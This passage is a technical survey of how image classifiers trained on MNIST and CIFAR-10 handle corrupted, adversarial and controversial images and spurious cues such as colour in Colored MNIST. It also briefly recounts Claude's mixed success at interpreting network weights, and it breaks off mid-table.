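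Claude was good at arithmetic on parts of a network. These networks keep a running average of how much each neuron's values vary. The average starts at 1 and retains nine tenths of its old value at each training step, so for a neuron whose values hardly vary, it is close to 0.9³, or 0.729, after three steps. Claude used numbers like this to work out, correctly, that one network had trained for about three steps. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it found a pattern of plus and minus signs in the last layer that separates the four kinds of vehicle from the six kinds of animal.

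Ahmed rearranged the outputs to test whether Claude had understood the classes or remembered their usual order. Claude found the four vehicle outputs in their new places, but gave them the names that CIFAR-10 normally assigns to those positions. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all wrongly. In another network, trained on satellite images and 99.57% accurate, Claude correctly noticed that a feature responding to dark green favoured one output, but it called that output "frog" when the class was trees.

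The case nearest to handwritten digits involved KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST. Claude correctly reasoned that the images must be grey, although the prompt described them as colour images. If the colour channels were identical, their weights would receive identical changes during training, so the differences between channels would stay within the range set by the random starting values, as they had. This reasoning was good but not conclusive, since two networks trained on colour photographs passed the same test. Claude also correctly inferred sparse strokes on a dark background, but it wrongly named the dataset as MNIST in two separate attempts, with 80% and 85% confidence.

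Ahmed concludes that Claude combined real local calculation with guesses drawn from famous datasets, and finds no sign that it traced the signal through the middle layers. Claude likewise reported reading the first and last layers closely and sampling the rest. The evidence is limited. Ahmed ran most conditions once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be beyond any reader, so a model with tools might do much better. Ahmed also prepared the KMNIST images in a way that happened to make their background look more like MNIST's. None of the networks had been trained on MNIST, so the study does not show how well Claude would read a real digit classifier.

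People who interpret weight pictures can make the same error. They already know that the network was trained on digits, which can lead them to see a curved blob as a "lower round stroke". Ahmed's rearranged outputs suggest a control for human readers too. Researchers could mix unlabelled eigenvector pictures from MNIST and KMNIST networks and ask people which strokes belong to which character.

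## How digit classifiers respond to images unlike their training data

Interpreting a network's weights is slow and, if the network has several layers, may not give a clear answer. Researchers can instead study how the network labels images that a rule and a pattern matcher should label differently, such as the shifted ring on the five-by-five grid.

A classifier can make two kinds of error on images unlike its training data. It can change its answer when the digit is still the same, as after a small shift, or keep its answer when the digit has changed, as when extra ink closes the left side of a 3 to make an 8. Most research has looked for the first kind.

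The experimenter also has to know what answer a rule would produce, which is not always obvious. Blur can close a narrow gap, and a stray line across the top of an open 4 creates a new enclosed region. A person ignores the line, but a program that counted holes would find one too many.

### Shifted, blurred and scribbled-on digits

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) built a standard test from changes like these. They selected 15 of 31 ways of altering an image, avoiding any that caused much the same failures as another. Four of the 15 shift, rotate, shear or resize the digit. Most of the others add noise, blur, fog, brightness, splotches or stray lines. One inverts a vertical stripe down the middle of the image, and another keeps only the edges found by a standard program, the Canny edge detector.

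Mu and Gilmer made each change strong enough to lower networks' accuracy while keeping the digit readable. A small convolutional network trained on ordinary MNIST labelled 99.22% of the ordinary test images correctly. It averaged 91.21% across the benchmark's 16 sets, one of which is the ordinary images, so its error rate was about eleven times as high. The table gives its accuracy on some of the changes, before and after extra training on the other 30 kinds of change.

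| Change | Trained on ordinary digits | After training on the 30 other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shear | 97.68% | 96.87% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 94.99% |
| Change of size | 96.01% | 85.40% |
| Rotation | 93.73% | 94.33% |
| Motion blur | 93.67% | 94.71% |
| Zigzag line | 91.79% | 96.13% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.47% | 75.36% |
| Edges only | 67.17% | 73.98% |
| Shift | 56.33% | 87.39% |

Shifted digits and edge images account for more than half of the first network's errors on altered images. The shift result is good evidence against a loop-counting rule, since moving a digit doesn't change its strokes or loops. A convolutional network can fail on shifted digits, even though it applies the same template everywhere in the image, because its last layers usually have separate weights for each part of the image and every training digit was centred. The edge result is harder to interpret, because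 the outline of a 1 is a closed loop and a program that counted loops would also get it wrong.

Mu and Gilmer chose changes that cause errors, so these figures do not estimate how often a network would fail in practice. They also judged by eye that the digits were still readable and did not measure how accurately people label them.

The extra training tested whether a network can learn, from many kinds of change, which properties of a digit matter. If it can, training on 30 kinds should help with the one left out. Averaged over all 31, accuracy on the kind left out rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, whereas training on all 31 together brought it to 98.0%. Accuracy on shifted digits rose a great deal, perhaps because other changes, such as rotation and elastic distortion, also put ink in unusual places. Accuracy on resized and striped digits fell. For the most part, the network seems to have learned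 to cope with particular disturbances, as a collection of templates would. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports an exception, in which training on images with random noise made a network significantly more accurate on MNIST-C.

Researchers still use tests of this kind. *RECAP* (2026) trains a prototype-based classifier only on clean MNIST digits and tests it on 75 altered sets, made by applying 15 changes at five strengths. It also calls this test MNIST-C, but the changes follow a benchmark for photographs and include snow and frost, so its scores are not comparable with Mu and Gilmer's. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) tests a classifier on misaligned, noisy, partly hidden and resized digits. The classifier's inputs describe the topology of an image, which covers properties such as the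 number of holes, so it starts with some of the information a rule could use.

Another approach is to prove that a change to an image cannot alter the classifier's answer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tried this on classifiers of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, using 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change. For one classifier, the method proved that a shear of strength 0.1 could not alter the answer on 76 of the 100 images, but at strength 0.2 it proved this for only 4. The method stopped after 20 minutes, so a missing proof does not always mean that the classifier would fail.

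### Small changes that add up

The changes in MNIST-C do not depend on the network under test. Someone who can study the network can cause more errors with smaller changes. Szegedy and colleagues discovered that such changes, often imperceptible, produce what are called adversarial examples. At first, many researchers attributed these to the highly nonlinear behaviour of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that a plain weighted sum is enough to produce them.

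Take a single template, with pixels running from 0 to 1, and suppose that an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative weight. Each pixel then raises the score by ε times the size of its weight. With n pixels and an average weight size of m, ignoring signs, the total is

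rise in score = ε × n × m

For an MNIST image, n is 784. If ε is 0.25 and m is 0.05, the rise is 0.25 × 784 × 0.05 = 9.8. Each pixel contributes only 0.0125 on average, but the total can reverse the answer. If the original score was −4, the function σ turns it into a probability of about 0.02, and the new score of 5.8 gives 0.997. (MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1. If the altered image has to stay between those limits, about half of the changes are impossible, and the rise is nearer 5.)

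Random changes of the same size affect the score much less, because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.05 and each pixel goes up or down by 0.25 at random, the score typically moves by 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35. A network can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail when a change lines up with its weights. The effect of an aligned change grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and that of a random change only in proportion to its square root, so larger images are more vulnerable to aligned changes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an example on photographs with changes of only 0.007 per pixel, too small to see. A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible on a digit, but people still read the digit easily.

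In a network with several layers, the attacker has no single set of weights to align the pixel changes with. But backpropagation can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, just as it does for each weight during training. The attacker then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the *fast gradient sign method*, and it takes only one backpropagation calculation per image.

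Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the attack on a classifier with one template, which told 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors. With ε at 0.25, its error rate rose to 99%, although the pattern of changes did not look like any part of a 3 or a 7. A maxout network, which has hidden layers, misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Combining twelve such networks did not help much, as they misclassified 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve.

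Different classifiers also tended to make the same mistakes. When the maxout network and a classifier with no hidden layer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that networks behave much like simple weighted sums trained on the same data. They also found that 45.3% of a maxout network's false detections in random noise were 5s, the same digit that Sanderson's network gave for noise.

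The linear argument is too simple to describe whole networks. As an image changes steadily, the output of many networks follows straight-line pieces joined at kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured these pieces and found more of them in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that the response is a single straight line near each image. The attack still works, presumably because the small effects only have to point the same way, not add up exactly.

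Pattern-based recognition can easily have the weakness that the linear argument describes, because it also adds up evidence from many pixels. A change of 0.25 in pixel values would hardly affect a hole-counter that first sorted pixels into ink and blank at a threshold of 0.5. But a template that sorted pixels the same way would be just as resistant, so resistance to the attack does not prove that a classifier uses a rule.

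Some networks seem to have acquired this sorting step through *adversarial training*, in which the training set includes freshly altered images with their correct labels. This training cut the maxout network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later versions of the method produced MNIST networks that withstand much stronger attacks. Mu and Gilmer note that one of these networks does so by treating pixels above about half brightness as ink. On MNIST-C, the three adversarially trained networks had average accuracies between 79% and 81%, compared with 91% for the plain network. One of them labelled only 10.36% of brightened digits correctly, no better than guessing, probably because the extra brightness raised the background above the threshold for ink.

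### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the correct label. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning that the feature is correlated with the correct label. They call it robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image, within a fixed limit, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. Training rewards only correct answers, so it does not favour robust features over useful ones that are fragile and invisible to people.

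Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations only exploited glitches in the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

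The new network was 63.3% accurate when the false labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. In a second version, all images of one class had the same false label, so anything a person could see in the images pointed to the wrong answer. The network was still 43.7% accurate. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and predict what the photographs show.

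One critic, Goh (2019), suspected in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations also contained faint traces of visible features. In a test with random labels, Goh attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to these traces. They are a weaker explanation for the second version, where the original visible features were still in the images and pointed to the wrong answer.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. Nakkiran altered images to deceive one network but not ten others trained for the same task. The alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the images made to deceive one network, accuracy on ordinary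 photographs was only 2.5%. Nakkiran also trained a network, using some wrong labels, to tell all-black images from all-white ones. A simple classifier could do this task even when the images were changed greatly, but the network changed its answer on almost every image when pixels changed by 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the bugs would still leave the examples that do.

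Researchers also disagree about whether these invisible features should count as real. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that they are of little use to networks that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in missing parts, while features that people can see remained useful. Li and colleagues therefore compare the invisible features to shortcuts that work for one kind of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives a more favourable account, in which some patterns that look meaningless alone occur together with patterns that people would recognise.

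Both kinds of adversarial example appear to be common. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then trained four copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether alterations made for the original also affected the copies. Those that did probably exploited a pattern in the data, while the others probably exploited a quirk of the original network. About 40% of the successful attacks hardly affected the copies when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, compared with 0.2% when the limit was 8/255. They found a similar shift on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

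SVHN is the dataset in this dispute closest to handwritten digits, so it is uncertain how far MNIST classifiers depend on patterns invisible to people. If they do, a network could classify an 8 using a real regularity in its images that a person would not recognise as part of the digit.

### Images made so that two models disagree

The tests described so far start from a real digit, and the experimenter has to assume that the correct answer has not changed. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, avoided this assumption by generating images that two classifiers confidently label differently and asking people which digits they saw. People cannot agree with both classifiers, so each image is evidence against at least one of them.

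One study compared nine MNIST classifiers. Most were *discriminative*, meaning they learn only to map images to labels. A *generative* classifier instead models what images of each class look like and picks the class whose model best fits the image. The simpler of the two generative classifiers, a Gaussian kernel density estimator, scores an image for each digit by how close its pixels are to those of that digit's training images.

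The other, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), contains ten networks, one per digit. Each has learned to compress images of its digit into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the images from the list. To classify a new image, the program searches for the list that makes each network produce its closest match to the image. From each match it estimates how likely the image would be as an example of that digit, then picks the digit with the highest estimate. The 7 network has learned to draw only 7s, so it should match a 3 badly, and none of the ten should match random noise well.

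To make an image that model A would label a 3 and model B a 7, Golan and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step. At each step they tried to raise the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability that the image contains a 3
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 7
- B's probability that it contains a 7
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 3

The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only when both models are confident and contradict each other. The models gave a separate probability for each digit, so they could also report several digits or none.

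Golan and colleagues made 20 controversial images for each of the 36 possible pairs of nine models, or 720 in total. They mixed these with 100 ordinary MNIST test images and showed them to 30 people online. For each image, people rated how probable it was that each of the ten digits was present, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. A model's score is the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over the 30 people.

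| Classifier | Errors on MNIST test | All 820 images | Controversial images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by Synthesis (generative) | 1.00% | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Capsule network, judged by how well it rebuilds the image | 0.29% | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Gaussian kernel density estimator (generative) | 3.21% | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Network hardened against changes of limited total size | 1.07% | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
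| Convolutional network, also trained on non-digits | 0.59% | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.42% | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| Capsule network | 0.24% | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Network hardened against changes of limited size per pixel | 1.47% | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Convolutional network | 0.47% | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |

When both models in a pair were ordinary discriminative models, the image generally looked meaningless to people, even though the two models confidently classified it as different digits. When ABS was paired with a discriminative model, the image almost always looked like the digit ABS assigned to it.

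Accuracy on the MNIST test was a poor guide to how well a model predicted people's ratings of the controversial images. The capsule network made the fewest test errors but was second worst at predicting the ratings, while the density estimator made the most test errors and was second best.

Golan and colleagues tested several other explanations for ABS's lead. A convolutional network trained on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs as well as digits still detected digits in images that looked meaningless. Ten separate discriminative networks, one per digit, and classifiers built on features from a large network trained on photographs were no closer to human judgement than a single discriminative network. Starting from real digits instead of noise did not change the ranking.

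But ABS came first overall mainly because 720 of the 820 images were controversial. On ordinary test digits, the discriminative models predicted people's ratings better. None of the nine models predicted a person's ratings as well as the other participants' average ratings did.

The density estimator only compares pixels with stored examples, which is almost pure pattern matching, and it also beat every discriminative model on the controversial images. ABS's success on them is therefore not evidence that it uses something like a human rule. Both models can give a low score to an image that resembles none of the digits, whereas a discriminative classifier learns only what separates the digits from one another. This advantage does not extend to every kind of unfamiliar image. On MNIST-C, ABS averaged 82.46% accuracy, below the plain network, with only 50.24% on shifted digits and 24.39% on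 striped ones. Some generative models are also vulnerable to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier raised the error rate of one from 0.88% to 97.5%.

Golan and colleagues repeated the study on CIFAR-10 with seven models and 60 people. A hybrid that learns both to label images and to model what they look like did best overall, with a correlation of 0.434. Two hardened networks came next, at 0.387 and 0.373, though the hybrid's lead over them was not significant on the controversial images alone. The density estimator, which had done so well on digits, came last at 0.114. Again, no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

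### What a wrong answer rules out

Someone who recognises an 8 by its two loops still recognises it when it is shifted a few pixels, and does not confidently see a 7 in speckle. The failures above therefore show that the classifiers in these studies do not apply the human rule, or at least not to every kind of image.

The classifiers could still be applying a rule other than loop-counting. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that the number of pixels above half brightness is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, presumably because an 8 takes a lot of ink. A classifier that answered "8" whenever this number was above some threshold would have all three marks of a rule: it would work on images outside the training range, ignore the position of the ink and fit on one line.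 It would also label a 1 drawn with a very thick pen as an 8. That error would be evidence against loop-counting but for the pixel-counting rule, so an experimenter has to state which rule is being tested.

A network may also fail before it applies any rule. Its later layers might combine loops according to a rule while its earlier layers fail to find loops in unfamiliar places. By the definition used here, the network as a whole would not be following a rule, because its answer would depend on where the loops were. But the remedy would be better loop detectors, and one would have to look at the neurons to discover this, because the final answers alone are not enough.

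### Classifiers that ignore too much

A classifier makes the opposite error when it gives the same answer even though the digit has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argued that protection against adversarial examples makes this error more common, and Tramèr and colleagues found the same a year later. A network protected in this way is trained to give the same answer to all images within some distance of a training image, which is a mistake if one of those images shows a different digit.

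The distance between two images is a poor guide to whether they show the same digit. On the five-by-five grid, the harmless shift changes eight pixels, while opening the hole changes only one. A classifier that ignored every change of up to eight pixels would handle the shift correctly but would also miss the gap. Avoiding this would require a measure of distance that always places images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as recognising digits perfectly, because any image could then be classified by its nearest labelled example.

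The researchers looked for small changes to an image that would make people see a different digit. Their program started from a test digit and found the most similar training image of a different digit, after trying small shifts and rotations. For one type of attack, it then copied over only the groups of pixels needed to change the digit. Changing 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

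When the program could change a few pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55 of 100 digits and changed about 26 pixels on average. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.3, it succeeded on 21 digits, and raising the limit to 0.4 increased this to 37. Changes made by hand within the 0.4 limit succeeded 88% of the time. The table shows how often three classifiers gave the same label as people after people had changed their answer.

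| Permitted change | Plain network | Analysis by Synthesis | Network hardened against changes of up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 58% | 56% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 18% | 16% |

The middle row is based on few images, because most changes of that size did not alter what people saw. But the plain network agreed with people most often in every row. In a further test, networks that had learned to resist larger changes agreed with people less often. ABS also did worse than the plain network here, although it had predicted people's judgements best in the study by Golan and colleagues.

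Even a network with a mathematical guarantee had this problem. Another team had proved that its network would give the original label to at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it relies on the assumption that a change of this size never turns one digit into another.

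Such a network can still score well on the MNIST test, because the test digits are centred, upright and cleanly drawn, and may not include any images like these. It can also rely on features that are too robust, such as the number of bright pixels, which still predicts an 8 when every pixel changes by 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tried to discourage this by shifting and rotating the training digits as well as altering their pixels. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often, but the labels from networks trained to resist large changes still matched less often than the plain network's.

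## What networks learn when two cues predict the label

Tests with altered digits can show that a network does not use a particular rule, but they often don't show what it uses instead. A real digit has many properties that predict its label, such as its loops and total ink, and nobody has a complete list of them. Some researchers therefore make training sets with main cues they have chosen themselves.

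Every training image carries two cues that predict the label, such as the shape of a digit and its colour. After training, the experimenter either tests the network on images whose cues predict different labels, to see which cue it follows, or scrambles one cue at a time and measures how far accuracy falls. A cue that predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change is called a *shortcut*.

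### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made Colored MNIST, the best-known dataset of this kind, for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They gave digits from 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 the label 1. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so someone who read every digit correctly would predict the label correctly only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. In training, red usually went with the label 1 and green with the label 0. The colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in another, but for only 10% in the test set.

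| What a classifier uses | First training set | Second training set | Both training sets | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Even a classifier that can use both shape and colour is most accurate in training when it always predicts the label that the colour indicates. The odds that the shape indicates the correct label are 3 to 1, while the odds for the colour are 85 to 15, or nearly 6 to 1, so the colour is more likely to be right when the two disagree. No classifier can therefore average more than 85% accuracy on new images from the two training sources.

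After ordinary training on both sets together, a network scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. The training score is above 85% probably because the network had memorised some of the labels. The test score is far worse than guessing, and is about what a network would get by following the shape on 11% of the images and the colour on the rest. The shapes were not too hard to learn, since a network trained on grey copies of the same images scored 73.5% on the training images and 73.0% on the test images.

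Colour is a very prominent cue. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) attributes about 25% of all the variation between images to colour in a similar set of red and green digits. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports shortcut learning on coloured digits with several loss functions, so the preference for colour does not depend on one way of scoring errors.

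### Looking for what stays the same

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that mixing two groups of writers, as the makers of MNIST did, discards useful information, because a cue that works equally well for both groups is more likely to work for a third. Their method, *invariant risk minimisation*, keeps training data from different sources separate and looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every set. In Colored MNIST, a red digit has the label 1 about 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, while a digit from 5 to 9 has the label 1 about 75% of the time in both.

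The practical version of the method adds a penalty to the usual cost:

cost = Σ (error in set e + λ × slope²)

The sum runs over the training sets. The slope measures how fast the error in a set would change if one multiplied all the network's outputs by a number slightly above 1. It is zero when the network's overall confidence is right for that set. λ controls how much the penalty counts.

Relying on colour incurs this penalty, but relying on shape does not. The function σ converts the network's output into a probability. If the network relies on colour, the correct output for a red digit is 1.39 in one set, which gives a probability of 80%, and 2.20 in the other, which gives 90%. The network must give the digit the same output in both sets, so it is overconfident in one, underconfident in the other, or both. If it relies on shape, an output of 1.10 gives 75%, which is correct in both sets.

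With this method, the network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test, not far below the 73.0% scored by the network given only grey digits.

Later comparisons were much less favourable to invariant risk minimisation. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had also co-written the original paper, trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives, including invariant risk minimisation, on seven datasets. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, did about as well as any of them. On coloured digits with the colours reversed at test, it scored 10.0% and invariant risk minimisation 10.1% when they chose each method's settings by accuracy on the training sources. Invariant risk minimisation reached 65.2% only when they chose its settings using images from the test source.

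This is a serious problem for users of the method. A network that ignores colour scores lower in training than one that follows it, so choosing settings by training accuracy selects the wrong network. Choosing them by test accuracy requires labelled images from the new conditions, which the user usually does not have. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the original experiment chose its settings by test performance, and on a variant of Colored MNIST the method did about as well as ordinary training. In the method's defence, *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that the original experiment used 25,000 images per training step and the later comparison fewer than 512. Using so few images makes it harder to estimate whether a cue behaves the same way in every set.

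### A digit stacked on a photograph

In Colored MNIST, colour was the better predictor in training. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested what networks do when the harder cue is almost as good as the easy one. They joined a digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one tall image. Every image in one class had a 0 and a car, and every image in the other had a 1 and a truck. They trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy.

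Shah and colleagues then randomised one half of each test image at a time. For example, they replaced the digit with one drawn at random from either class, so that it no longer predicted the label. Randomising the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, whereas randomising the photographs had no effect. Yet one of the four designs could classify cars and trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

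They call this preference extreme because the networks relied essentially on the digit alone. A network that used both cues should become less confident when a 0 appears with a truck, but these networks' output scores stayed essentially the same. Increasing the number of harder cues did not help either. In artificial data with one easy cue and 249 harder ones, each sufficient to predict the label, a network with 2,000 hidden neurons used only the easy cue.

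Two common remedies also failed to make networks use the harder cues in these datasets. Combining several separately trained networks did not help, because each had learned to rely on the same easy cue. Networks given adversarial training did not use the harder cues either.

Networks may still be able to learn the harder cue. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the stacked images and treats the strongest components of a network's weight tables as its most important features. With this approach, it finds networks that do use the photograph. This is compatible with the original result, which concerned the networks that standard training produces, but it shows that a suitable method can find other solutions.

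### Are the data at fault?

A network that follows colour in Colored MNIST has learned a cue that does predict the label in its training data. The experimenter knows that shape is the intended cue, but nothing in the pooled training images indicates this, and a person who saw only those images and their labels might also conclude that red means 1. The stacked images are even more ambiguous, because "0 or 1" and "car or truck" are both reasonable descriptions of the task, and both fit the training data.

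Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) give evidence that the data matter a great deal in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They filled the strokes of handwritten digits with ten textures, one for each digit, and varied how often the texture matched the digit. They trained simple classifiers on ten fixed descriptions of the images. Some came from large pretrained networks, others from networks with random weights, and one was the raw pixels. The table gives the averages.

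| Texture matched the digit in training | Accuracy on images like those in training | Accuracy when texture and digit conflict | Answers that follow the texture in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 76.6% | 56.8% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

Ordinary test accuracy rises down the table, while the ability to recognise the digit without help from the texture falls. Choosing the classifier with the highest ordinary score would therefore mean choosing one that hardly recognises digits. The largest change comes between 75% and 100%, when the last training images in which the texture and the digit disagree are removed. Because the descriptions were fixed, the experiment shows how easily a classifier built on them picks up a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence of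 what a whole network would learn.

The data are only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the easy cue less reliable than the harder ones. A single threshold on the easy cue gave the right label 95% of the time. Each harder cue always predicted the label correctly, but its values were divided into seven bands that alternated between the two labels. When the easy cue was absent, the networks learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy on new data. When it was present, they relied on it alone and stayed at about 95%, even after a search over four training settings.

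The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above what the easy cue alone can provide. They had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a harder cue that would have explained them. Both solutions fit the training data almost equally well, so the choice between them came from the *inductive bias* of the networks and their training, which is whatever leads to one solution rather than another that fits equally well.

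Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real images in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. They studied tasks that depend on fine texture, such as classifying fabrics or types of ground, and split each image into patterns of brightness that vary slowly across it, such as shading, and patterns that vary quickly. Networks based most of their decisions on a few of the slowly varying patterns. When the researchers removed those patterns from both the training and the test images, ordinary test accuracy rose by up to 10%, and accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. The networks had therefore been neglecting more useful cues, even on images from the same source as the training images. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6%.

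### When a network keeps the harder cue

Recent work has begun to identify the conditions under which a network moves beyond an easy cue. One is the amount of training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way of describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has a fixed part, which specifies the classifier, and a part that grows with the number of images N:

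total length = bits to describe the classifier + N × bits per label

The second part is the number of bits needed to specify the labels, given the classifier's predictions. If colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and shape 95%, each label takes about 0.72 bits with colour and 0.29 with shape, so using shape saves about 0.44 bits per image. If the shape classifier takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour classifier, its total is shorter only when there are more than about 2,300 images.

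Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST that let them vary how reliable each cue was. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. Across many settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The idealised learner switches abruptly, but real networks switched gradually, using both cues in between.

On this theory, no number of images would make a network switch from colour to shape on the original Colored MNIST. Colour is the simpler cue there and also the more predictive one, leaving 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label compared with 0.81 for shape.

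More data can even make networks rely less on shape. Marty and colleagues also put a small watermark in the last column of pixels. They drew it from a bank of patterns that differed between the training sources. The watermarks were highly predictive, but a network had to memorise each pattern to use them. Networks ignored the watermarks when data were limited and relied on them instead of shape when data were plentiful. Reliance on shape was greatest at an intermediate amount of data.

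The number of training examples that contradict the easy cue also matters. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a network trained on a task where the label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input is informative alone. A third input agrees with the label in most training examples. They proved that if exceptions become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, the network approaches 100% accuracy where the third input agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees. This happens even with about as many examples as would be enough to learn the true relation if the third input were uninformative. If the share of exceptions stays fixed, early evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true relation too and retains the easy cue in a separate group of neurons.

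Digits whose colour usually goes with a different label may have more influence when each training step is large. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that networks trained at high learning rates relied less on the shortcut, including on Colored MNIST. During training, a neuron's use of colour grew and then collapsed after one large change to its weights, presumably because the network had just misclassified some of these digits.

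A network can also lose a harder cue after learning it. Park and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with textures that predicted the label no better than chance. On images whose texture pointed to the wrong class, the networks were 30.5% accurate. After one pass through images in which the texture usually predicted the label, accuracy fell to 4.7%, and after 48 it was zero. In a similar experiment with digits, an attention-based network resisted the textures much better than a small convolutional one, so a network's design affects how fast it loses the harder cue.

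### Which cue a network uses and how it uses it

A classifier that answers 1 for red and 0 for green is following a rule, as would one that counts bright pixels, so reliance on a shortcut is not evidence of pattern-based recognition. It shows which cue a network uses, but the network might apply that cue as a rule or compare it, along with many other features, with its training examples.

Dasgupta and colleagues designed a test that separates the two questions. Suppose objects have a colour and a shape, and green ones are "daxes" and purple ones "feps", whatever their shape. The learner never sees a green circle in training, then has to name one. The objects it does see in training depend on which of three conditions it is in.

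| Condition | Training examples | Prediction if it uses a rule | Prediction if it uses similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
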